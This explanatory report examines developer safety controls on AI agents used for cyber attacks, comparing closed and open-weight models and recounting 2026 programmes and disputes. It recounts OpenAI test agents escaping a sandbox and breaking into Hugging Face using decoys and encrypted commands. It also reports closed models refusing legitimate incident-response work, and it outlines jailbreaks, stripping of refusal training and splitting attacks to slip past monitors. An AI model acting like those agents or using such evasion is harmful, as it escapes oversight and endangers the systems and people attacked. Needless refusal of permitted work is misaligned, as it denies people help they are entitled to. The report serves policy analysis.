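# Developers' safety controls against the misuse of AI agents, and what happens when capable models are released without them

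## What developers control when they run a model, and what they lose when they publish it

To prevent misuse, companies that build large AI models train them to decline certain requests. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also screen what users send, watch for abuse, close accounts and switch the model off. When someone downloads a model and runs it privately, only the training still applies. This difference matters most in computer security, where the skills that help a defender find and test a software flaw also help an attacker.

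### Weights, agents and misuse

A model's *weights* are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that its developer adjusts during training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a *closed model* keeps the weights, and users can reach the model only through a service run by the developer or its partners. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an *open-weight model*. People often call such models open source, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) points out that most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data.

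*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) distinguishes a model from a system, which it defines as one or more models together with other components, such as a user interface or content filters. When a developer publishes a model's weights, it releases the model without most of the developer's safeguards, because those are part of the system.

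An *agent* is a model that somebody has given tools and a goal, and that carries out many steps with little human input. It may browse the web, create files or hand parts of the job to other agents. This report is about *agent misuse*, a person's deliberate use of an agent to do harm, rather than agents that break rules without being asked to. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* recounts how OpenAI's agents hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, in July 2026. That was not misuse, because no malicious customer had given them that target. OpenAI's later safety work on its Astra model was aimed at both problems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Some of the same monitoring works for both, but the remedies differ, since closing an account achieves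 nothing when its owner did nothing wrong.

### One harmful request to a closed model

Suppose someone with an ordinary account asks an agent to find a flaw in a hospital's records system, write an *exploit* for it (working code that uses a software flaw to do something the software's owner did not allow) and copy the patients' files to an outside machine. A developer's *deployment controls* are the measures it runs around a model while serving it. Together with the model's training, they form a series of layers. The details differ between developers, but the request would reach the layers in roughly the following order.

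First, the developer knows whose account a request comes from. Under *trusted access*, vetted users such as security teams can use functions that the developer blocks for everyone else. OpenAI set out three levels for its model GPT-5.5: standard safeguards by default, more precise ones for verified defensive work, and a specialised version, with stronger verification, for authorised attack exercises. An individual who wants trusted access must pass a government ID check and, from 1 September 2026, must also log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a credential tied to a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The hospital's attacker has passed no such check, which does not by itself stop the request but does subject it to the stricter default rules.

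The model itself may then decline a harmful request. *Refusal training* teaches it to do this, and the effect is stored in the model's weights. The training can fail, because users look for *jailbreaks*, prompts that get round a model's safeguards. OpenAI therefore describes trained refusals as one layer, backed by classifiers, later detection and the disruption of threats.

A *classifier* is a separate model that reads requests, outputs or actions and blocks or flags those that look harmful. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups for the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a closed model it released in June 2026. The hospital request falls into two of them. Copying stolen data to an attacker's machine is a prohibited use. Writing an exploit is "high-risk dual use", since security testers also do it in their ordinary work, and their requests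 differ from an attacker's in who is asking and with whose permission. Anthropic intends to block both on Fable 5, but the second only until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. It also sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, which means that legitimate users face needless refusals.

If the request gets past the classifiers, perhaps because the user has reworded it, the developer can still examine the whole session. A tenth variant of a question about a hospital server, sent after nine were blocked, is much stronger evidence of misuse than a single oddly phrased question. Developers do some of this monitoring afterwards, by searching their records for patterns of abuse, and some while the agent is still working. Axios reported that on Astra, a flag could slow, pause or stop a task.

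Some cases need human judgement, and OpenAI enforces its rules with both automatic and human-led review, according to ITPro. A reviewer can find out things that a classifier has trouble determining, such as whether the user holds a contract to test the hospital's defences. If the user doesn't, the developer can ban the account and report it, as Anthropic did in 2026 after it discovered uses of Claude that could have supported biological weapons development. Developers can also restrict an account's access instead of banning it. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for software developers, explains that accounts that had lost access to one of its coding models could regain it by joining the trusted-access scheme, and that the company planned to move from checks on whole accounts to checks on single requests.

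The last layer is repairing safeguards after someone finds a way past them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how researchers at Amazon found a way past that model's safeguards, and how Anthropic then trained an improved classifier to block the technique. The company could apply the new classifier to every user at once because Fable 5 runs only on infrastructure that Anthropic or its partners control. How often each of these layers works has to be measured, and the developers do not claim that any of them is perfect.

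### The same request to a self-hosted copy

*Self-hosting* means running a downloaded model on one's own or rented computers, where the developer can't see how it is used. The attacker who gives the hospital request to a self-hosted open-weight model faces far fewer obstacles.

| Layer | Where it runs | On a self-hosted copy |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Developer's account system | Gone; the user needs no account |
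| Refusal training | In the weights | Present until someone removes it |
| Input and output classifiers | Beside the model, on the developer's service | Gone, unless the user chooses to run them |
| Monitoring across a session | Developer's service and records | Gone; the developer has no records |
| Human review | Developer's staff | Gone; the staff see nothing |
| Account ban | Developer's account system | Gone; there is no account to close |
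| Update after misuse | Developer's service | Reaches only users who install it |

Refusal training is the only layer on this list that remains part of the model when its weights are published. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion, which is hard to dismiss as a competitor's criticism because Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, helped write the framework. A developer may also publish content filters with its weights. These help honest businesses that build on the model, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone who has the model can trivially disable them.

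People can also remove an open-weight model's refusal training after its release. A *modified copy* is a version that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses. The hospital's attacker does not need the skill to make one because, as Tse and colleagues observe, a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Experiments can test how much effort the removal takes, and whether a developer can build a more durable safeguard into the weights, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

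A developer that publishes a model loses information as well as control. An attempted attack on a closed model leaves a record that the company can learn from, even when the attack succeeds. The developer does not find out about attacks on self-hosted copies, so it cannot use them to find and fix weaknesses.

Two facts make this difference smaller. The largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run, and Tse and colleagues infer from this that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced users. Many people who use open-weight models do not run them on their own machines. The Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, notes that companies also host these models in the cloud. A hosting company can in principle check identities and screen traffic much as a developer can, but the original developer does not control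 whether it does, and users can go elsewhere.

### Why agents make monitoring harder

A chatbot's harmful output is usually text, which a classifier can judge before anyone reads it, but an agent may do harm through a series of actions, none of which is harmful alone. Someone could divide the hospital job into steps: list the machines on a network, see what software they run, test one of them for a known weakness, and copy a database to another address. The hospital's own administrator might ask for any of these as part of normal work. Anthropic's low-risk group, where it expects to allow many requests, includes scanning publicly accessible systems and searching for flaws that other tools already find.

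A monitor that reads one message at a time will therefore miss the attack. To catch it, a monitor has to assess the steps together. OpenAI describes monitoring of this type for its internal use of models, which proceeds in stages and examines the agent's tool actions and the full sequence of activity. Judging a sequence is harder than judging a single message, because the same steps can be an attack or an authorised security test. Wrongly halting an agent can also do more harm than wrongly blocking a question, because hours of work may be lost. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt long-running tasks that had nothing to do with security.

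Even a good monitor covers only the activity on its own service. A user could spread the steps over several accounts or companies, so that no single developer would see the whole sequence. One of the remaining research priorities listed by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues is monitoring groups of agents for coordinated misuse. When users host an agent themselves, nobody else monitors it. They also decide which tools it has and whether to confine it to a *sandbox*, an environment that limits what it can access.

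### Three kinds of release

A company can keep its model's weights private, run the model as a service and still check little of what its customers do. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues attribute the recent rise in nonconsensual AI-made sexual images partly to open models and partly to commercial providers without effective safeguards. A comparison of release policies thus needs at least three categories: closed with strong controls, closed with weak controls, and open-weight. These categories overlap a little because some developers let customers retrain a closed model through the developer's own service. Tse and colleagues warn that such retraining can override the model's safeguards.

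A closed model with weak controls may be as useful as an open-weight one to someone planning an attack this week. But its developer still holds the only copy of the weights, so it can add a classifier or shut the model down later, and a government can order it to do so. Fable 5 shows how quickly a closed model can be withdrawn. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, after learning of the Amazon finding, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for every user. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic maintained that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work, so the withdrawal may have been unnecessary.

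In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to the earlier version. No company or government could do the same with an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues give the example of gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI later published and which users were downloading more than three million times a month. The developer can stop offering the file, and sites such as Hugging Face can take it down. Both steps put off casual users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but a motivated person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. A developer can also make a dangerous model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, but existing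 copies keep working.

This permanence is also part of what users of open weights want. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists among the benefits of such a model a dependable base that its provider cannot change or discontinue.

Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, but a developer can approach it in steps. Z.AI first had vetted security partners test its model GLM-5.3, then widened access through its own service, and released the weights last. Until that final step, the company could still have turned back. A developer can also lose control of a closed model if someone steals its weights, because the thief would have the model without any of the controls around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025.

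### What is in dispute

People who accept all of this still disagree about what deployment controls are worth. Some think every developer of a capable model should run them; Anthropic wants strong regulation that applies equally across frontier developers. Others think open release is justified despite misuse. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, conceded "real and distinct risks" in a July 2026 letter but still urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, CBS News reported. Still others think controls only give defenders time to prepare during the *lag*, the time between a closed model's reaching a capability and an open-weight model's matching it. UK AISI also describes the lag as time to prepare, but does not say that controls achieve nothing else. The choice between these views depends on five disputed questions: how well the controls hold on closed models,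 how quickly open models catch up, which safeguards survive publication of the weights, whether wider access has led to more harm, and who besides the developer can apply controls. The question about harm depends on *marginal risk*, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools.

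## The case for deployment controls at every capable developer

The most demanding of the three views is that every developer of a capable model should run deployment controls. Anthropic and OpenAI make most of the argument for it, and UK AISI, a government body that tests their models, supplies some of the evidence. The argument starts with what a developer can see on its own servers and ends with a claim about what its rivals should do, which is the hardest part to establish.

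### From one account to every developer

A developer that catches one abuser can make misuse harder for others. CBS News reported that Anthropic used what it learned from the biological misuse of Claude to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic has also asked security researchers to report ways around Fable 5's safeguards through HackerOne, a service for reporting flaws.

Someone misusing a closed model also has to get past its safeguards repeatedly. Suppose an attack takes 20 harmful steps, and the safeguards miss each one nine times out of ten. The chance that all 20 get through is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. Once the safeguards catch one step, the developer can examine the whole session and close the account, and the abuser must start again under another identity. Someone running a self-hosted copy loses only the time spent on a failed attempt.

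This calculation assumes that each step passes or fails independently, which is often false, because a disguise that gets one step past a classifier may work for all 20. Anthropic has drafted a five-level scale of jailbreak severity that takes this into account. A jailbreak's level depends on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily others can obtain it. Anthropic notes that a technique that works on many tasks is more likely to cover every step of an operation. A quick fix helps more against such a technique than extra layers do, and the scale accounts for jailbreaks that a developer can't fix quickly.

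Controls would be bad policy if they also kept defenders from using the models. Many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable blocked its analysis as an apparent exploit attempt, so it used open-weight models instead. Closed developers offer trusted access to address this problem.

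The argument so far gives each company a reason to control its own model. Extending it to every capable developer requires the further premise that a safeguard loses most of its value once people can get the same function elsewhere. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 already imply this. The company tries to stop the model from finding flaws that no other widely available model can find, but allows it to find the rest, since attackers gain little and defenders can fix them. Anthropic's severity scale follows the same principle. In one hypothetical example, a jailbreak leads a model to find Log4Shell, a real flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then if no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

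A developer's safeguards protect less if another developer releases an equally capable model without any. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic predicted that within six to 12 months many other companies would have models comparable to its most capable one, and could release them without safeguards.

When one firm drops a safeguard, the same safeguard at other firms becomes useless only if the unprotected model is as capable and as easy to use as the protected ones. But not all attackers need the best model. OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan acknowledges that even mid-tier systems can give criminals a meaningful advantage. Controls on the leading models therefore leave much ordinary crime unaffected, which is a reason to apply controls to more than the few leading developers.

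A requirement that covered only some developers could backfire. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that any regulation would need to be global, which he says feels impossible today. He wants the US government to make clear that it will not ban models with advanced cyber abilities, because defenders might otherwise turn to Chinese models.

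### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and gave it to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic judged the model better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. UK AISI later reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated multistep cyber attacks.

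Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access to the model. They could scan their own and open-source software for flaws, and run simulated attacks to test their defences. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Partners agreed to share what they learned where they could, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days.

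By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

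Anthropic does not state how many of the 10,000 have been independently confirmed. Its separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects gives some idea of how accurate such counts are. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it reported in that scan as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) deserved the rating. More than a quarter of those checked were therefore real but less severe than the model had rated them.

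Repairs came more slowly. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of the open-source software, who had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic thinks it missed some patches, but it acknowledges that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down. The delay weakens the case for restricted release somewhat, because a flaw that defenders have found but not fixed is still open to attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers secure their software. The number of flaws found or patched doesn't measure how many attacks the restriction itself prevented.

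On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to its Mythos model to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, provided each met its security requirements. It declined to name them, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported. Anthropic regarded restricted release as temporary and wanted to offer the same abilities to everyone, but wrote that it did not yet have strong enough safeguards and knew of no other developer that did. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public with deliberately conservative safeguards, and it was still deciding who should get the less restricted Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

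On 6 October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into an enlarged scheme with three tiers, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*. Individuals, such as independent researchers, must show a government photo ID and can apply only for Defense Access, which covers work like malware analysis. Red Team Access allows up to 75 approved users per organisation to write exploits and carry out authorised simulated attacks. Specialized Access, for at most 25 users per organisation, covers tests on systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Even at that level, Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage. It also keeps members' data, with some exceptions, to look for misuse.

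### OpenAI's trusted access and the limits on Astra

OpenAI calls its trusted access programme Daybreak. Daybreak Blue is for everyday defensive work, and Daybreak Red is for authorised attack exercises and research into flaws. Under OpenAI's current terms, what a user gets depends on the model as well as the tier.

| Tier | Who can apply | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
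| Standard | No application needed | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | No access |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | No access |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | Separate approval needed |

OpenAI considers an applicant's identity and intended use, the risk, and how much the applicant could strengthen security more widely. A commercial contract does not guarantee approval. Approved users must switch on the reduced safeguards, may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not pass their access on to customers.

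The tiers differ sharply on the most dangerous work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of the requests with its standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model for Red users, completed 95.0%. Blue access removes the safeguards around the model, so the small increase suggests that refusal training blocked most of the requests. The test did not measure how well OpenAI chooses who gets access.

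OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra more tightly when it released the model on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI judges that Astra, if suitably equipped, could find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and develop new exploits for them without a human directing every step. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the general version reviews and patches code but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real.

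At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full abilities. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the group included the US government and companies already in the trusted-access programme, but OpenAI would not name the companies. It planned to watch how Astra performed for this group before widening access.

Under both schemes, private companies decide which defenders get the best tools. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may need such a model as much as a bank does, but will find that need harder to prove. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools, but about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview in June. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually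 be the best organisation to run large security projects of this kind.

### What Amodei and Brockman asked for

In July 2026 the dispute turned to whether governments should restrict open weights at all. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had nearly matched the performance of the leading US models, and dozens of technology companies signed a letter opposing restrictions. OpenAI signed it and Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

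Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website. He denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he opposed a proposal, reportedly under discussion among US officials, to stop US businesses from using Chinese ones. He argued that the proposal would do nothing about misuse because the people who misuse models are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

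To address misuse, Amodei mainly asked for mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks, where alignment means whether a model reliably behaves as its developers intend. He welcomed proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He also asked for limits on sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and on industrial-scale *distillation*, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Those limits were mainly meant to stop authoritarian governments from overtaking the United States in AI, which worries him more than misuse does.

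Amodei disagreed with the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He was most doubtful about biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence takes years. But he wanted tests to settle whether open models are riskier, and he mentioned research that might make them safer.

He did not specify what should happen to a model that fails. This is the central question for an open-weight model, because the surest remedy is to withhold the weights. A rule requiring that would ban the release of particular models' weights, even if open weights remained legal in general. Developers also have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends measures to make "selective openness" safer and more sustainable.

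On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in *The Defender's Window* that an open-weight model due at the end of the month seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not name the model, but his essay linked to GLM-5.3, as The Next Web pointed out in *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*. Z.AI staged the model's release, which delayed the weights by about two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

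Brockman urged organisations to give their security teams AI agents, check their own systems immediately and work through their backlogs of known flaws. He also asked AI companies, security firms and software maintainers to share confirmed findings and fixes. He did not ask for mandatory testing, limits on release or a ban. He said OpenAI had restricted its cyber capabilities to give defenders an advantage, but that open-weight models only a few months behind the frontier had since appeared. This is a better argument for hurrying than for universal controls, and it fits the view that controls only buy time at least as well as it fits the case for requiring them everywhere.

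### The commercial objection

Companies that sell access to closed models would benefit if governments restricted free alternatives. Critics accused Anthropic of seeking such restrictions, and Fox Business' *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp* names the head of software company Palantir among Amodei's critics. Closed models can cost much more. Z.AI charged $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3, against $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview, although the two models are not equally capable. OpenAI has a further interest, since Fortune reports that it sees sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. Brockman's essay recommends OpenAI's products by name, though he says competitors offer alternatives.

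Amodei replied that he had never aimed to protect US AI companies from competition, and he cited such protection as a drawback of the ban he opposed. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. The tests he proposed would also apply to Anthropic's models.

The companies' positions do not always match their commercial interests. OpenAI sells closed models but signed the letter defending open ones. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, all launch partners in Glasswing, also signed it. Nvidia does have a commercial reason to defend open weights, because it sells chips to people who run downloaded models.

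In his reply, Amodei answers the charge that he wants a ban, but applying the same tests to open and closed models could still favour closed developers. If a closed developer's model fails, the developer can add classifiers on its own servers and try again, but an open-weight developer cannot do this for copies that people host themselves. This may be unfair or may reflect a real difference in danger, depending on what the tests measure. An open-weight model that added nothing to what people could already download would pass a test of marginal risk, even if it looked dangerous in isolation.

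## The case for open release despite misuse

People who defend open release accept that some users will misuse open-weight models and that the developer can't stop them. They give four arguments for releasing the models anyway: defenders need capable models they can run and alter themselves, outsiders can study an open model, a few companies would otherwise control the technology, and only the harm a release adds should count against it. Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the rest, and the arguments don't all support releasing the same models.

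### The July 2026 letter

The technology companies that wrote to US policymakers on 24 July 2026 argued for open release mainly on the grounds of defence, scrutiny and competition. About two dozen organisations, including Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on its first day (AI News, 2026). By August the list had grown to about 270 names. Nvidia and Microsoft led the effort (Fortune, 2026), and OpenAI signed later (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Eight of Glasswing's 11 outside launch partners also signed, even though they had early access to a restricted model.

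The signers ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open weights. They also want the government to widen access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, and to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods. They defend distillation as a normal technique, but want targeted legal and commercial measures against companies that unlawfully extract value from closed models.

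The letter gives no test for when a restriction would stop being premature. Its signers favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which works for a closed model because the developer can react once the harm appears. But by the time an open-weight model has demonstrably caused serious harm, nobody can recall it. The only misuse the letter discusses is cyber attack, which leaves out biology, where Amodei thought the case for openness was weakest.

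### Defenders need models they can run and alter

The signers argue that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They had an example in the break-in at Hugging Face earlier that month.

According to Kumari, in *Decoded*, OpenAI had been testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, with some of their safeguards deliberately reduced. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. They were supposed to stay in a sandbox. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, recounts how they escaped through a previously unknown flaw in a program called Artifactory, then set up a base on an unsecured service run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. From there they attacked Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July.

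The agents got in through the system that processes user-uploaded datasets. They collected credentials and moved through several internal groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets.

An AI system that sorts Hugging Face's security alerts helped catch the intrusion. The team then had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions. Most had failed, some were decoys, and the agents had split up and encrypted many of their commands.

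Hugging Face first sent this material to leading closed models through their developers' services. An investigator can't ask a model what an attack command does without including the command, and the services blocked the requests. Hugging Face attributed this to safeguards that "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Its later technical report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Forlini quotes its statement that they "refused a large part of that work".

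The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, and ran it on the company's own computers. With its help, they rebuilt the timeline, traced which credentials the agents had touched and separated real damage from decoys. They also deciphered most of the encrypted commands, according to the extract in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Hugging Face says AI analysis took hours for work that would usually take days. The data, including the credentials in the logs, also stayed inside the company.

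Hugging Face also benefited from another company's changes to the model. It used a compressed version of GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had published, according to noze's company blog post *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Compression reduces the memory a model needs, and third parties can compress a model only if they have its weights.

Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own computers before an incident. It said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it passed its complaint on to the providers. It did not yet know whether the attacker was using a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open one. The attack in fact came from a closed developer's own models, whose safeguards the developer had reduced for a test, so the break-in doesn't show what ordinary customers can do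 with either kind of model.

The Hugging Face attack supports the claim that defenders sometimes need a model with fewer restrictions, but it gives less support to the claim that they need one as capable as the attacker's. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* compares GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5, which is older than the models that attacked Hugging Face. GLM-5.2 was still good enough to reconstruct what those models did. Finding unknown flaws before an attacker does may require a stronger model than reading logs afterwards. Defenders who already have a copy of GLM-5.2 can keep using it whether or not anyone publishes a more dangerous successor.

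### What wrongly blocked work costs

Hugging Face does not say how much time it lost to the refusals. The loss was probably small because it had a substitute, as supporters of open weights would expect. A company without one would have had to examine thousands of actions by hand while stolen credentials might still have been in use.

Even an accurate classifier will block many legitimate users if attackers are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 security requests comes from an attacker, and a classifier blocks 90% of attackers' requests and 5% of legitimate ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it blocks 90 from attackers and 4,995 from legitimate users, so about 98% of the blocked requests are legitimate. These figures are invented, but the problem is general, and it is worse for incident response because those requests contain real attack code.

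Nobody has reliably measured how much defensive work is lost this way. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, cited a case in which the Chinese model Kimi K3 fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that this figure came from one developer's use of the model, not from a known benchmark.

### Could trusted access meet the need?

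Developers of closed models can reply that Hugging Face needed an exemption from the safeguards, which they already offer. Before the break-in, OpenAI allowed vetted defenders to use GPT-5.5 for malware analysis. Its current scheme lists incident response among the uses of Daybreak Blue. Hugging Face did not say in its disclosure whether it had applied for such access.

A company investigating its own servers would probably qualify for Blue, though an administrator has to submit the application. An outside firm hired to investigate needs its own approval, because the client can't share its access. Individuals aged 18 or over can also apply for Blue, but they can't apply for Daybreak Red, and OpenAI reduces refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol only under Red. A volunteer who maintains important software alone can therefore get reduced refusals only on older models.

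Speed is a bigger problem in an emergency. A company that first applied after discovering a break-in would need an answer within hours, but OpenAI reviews each application and publishes neither a review time nor an emergency procedure. Some safeguards remain even after approval, and a user whose clearly defensive request is blocked must write to the support team with the details.

A company that had applied for trusted access in advance could start at once. Following Hugging Face's advice also takes preparation, because an organisation can't easily choose, install and vet a large model in the middle of an attack. For organisations that plan ahead, speed does not clearly favour open weights. Many smaller organisations also lack the hardware to run a model like GLM-5.2, so trusted access would suit them better.

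Open weights would keep two advantages even if approval were faster. No company can refuse the user or later withdraw the model, and sensitive data can stay on the user's own systems. By default, Daybreak does not include a promise that OpenAI will keep none of the customer's data. Even if it did, a customer responding to a security breach would have to send stolen credentials to another company's servers.

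### Scrutiny and research

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, give several reasons why researchers need access to model weights. Some work on how models function internally is impossible without them. Other experiments can be repeated only if no developer changes or retires the model. A closed model's safeguards can also block legitimate studies, such as simulations of how people behave online, which have to include abusive speech.

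They add that researchers cannot answer every question about a model from its weights alone. To learn whether a model picked up a bias from its training data, for instance, researchers need the data, which most open-weight developers withhold. Publishing weights makes scrutiny possible but doesn't guarantee that anyone will do it.

The July letter goes further and argues that this scrutiny makes AI safer, as it did for open-source software. Its signers warn that closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. The Hugging Face break-in supports this warning, and the developer initially missed that failure too. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack. However, the failure lay in how OpenAI ran and monitored a test,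 and publishing its models' weights would not have revealed it.

The comparison with open-source software also holds less well for fixing flaws than for finding them. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source program, the maintainers publish a fix, and honest users protect themselves by installing it. But people who want to misuse an open-weight model have no reason to install a fix to its safeguards. Amodei disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely, CBS News reported, but neither side offered a measurement.

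### Control by a few firms

A closed developer alone decides what its model will and won't do, which Kapoor and colleagues consider a problem when so much else depends on the model. They also warn of *monoculture*, in which many products rely on the same model and share its faults. They compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in widely used processors that exposed a large share of the world's computers at once. Open weights reduce both problems because users can adapt a model or switch to another.

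The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 is a strong example in favor of open release. Every customer lost access because of one government order, whereas users with their own copy of an open-weight model would have carried on working.

Sacks went further and accused the leading closed labs, which he called a duopoly, of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Anthropic denies this, but the argument about concentrated power does not depend on the companies' motives, because well-meaning companies can also make mistakes or give in to pressure.

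Open weights do less to reduce concentration further up the supply chain. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing for Llama 2, a family of open-weight models from 2023, cost around $6 million at early-2024 cloud prices. Few organisations could pay that, and open weights don't reduce chipmakers' market power. Users of open-weight models therefore still rely on a small number of wealthy developers to keep releasing them.

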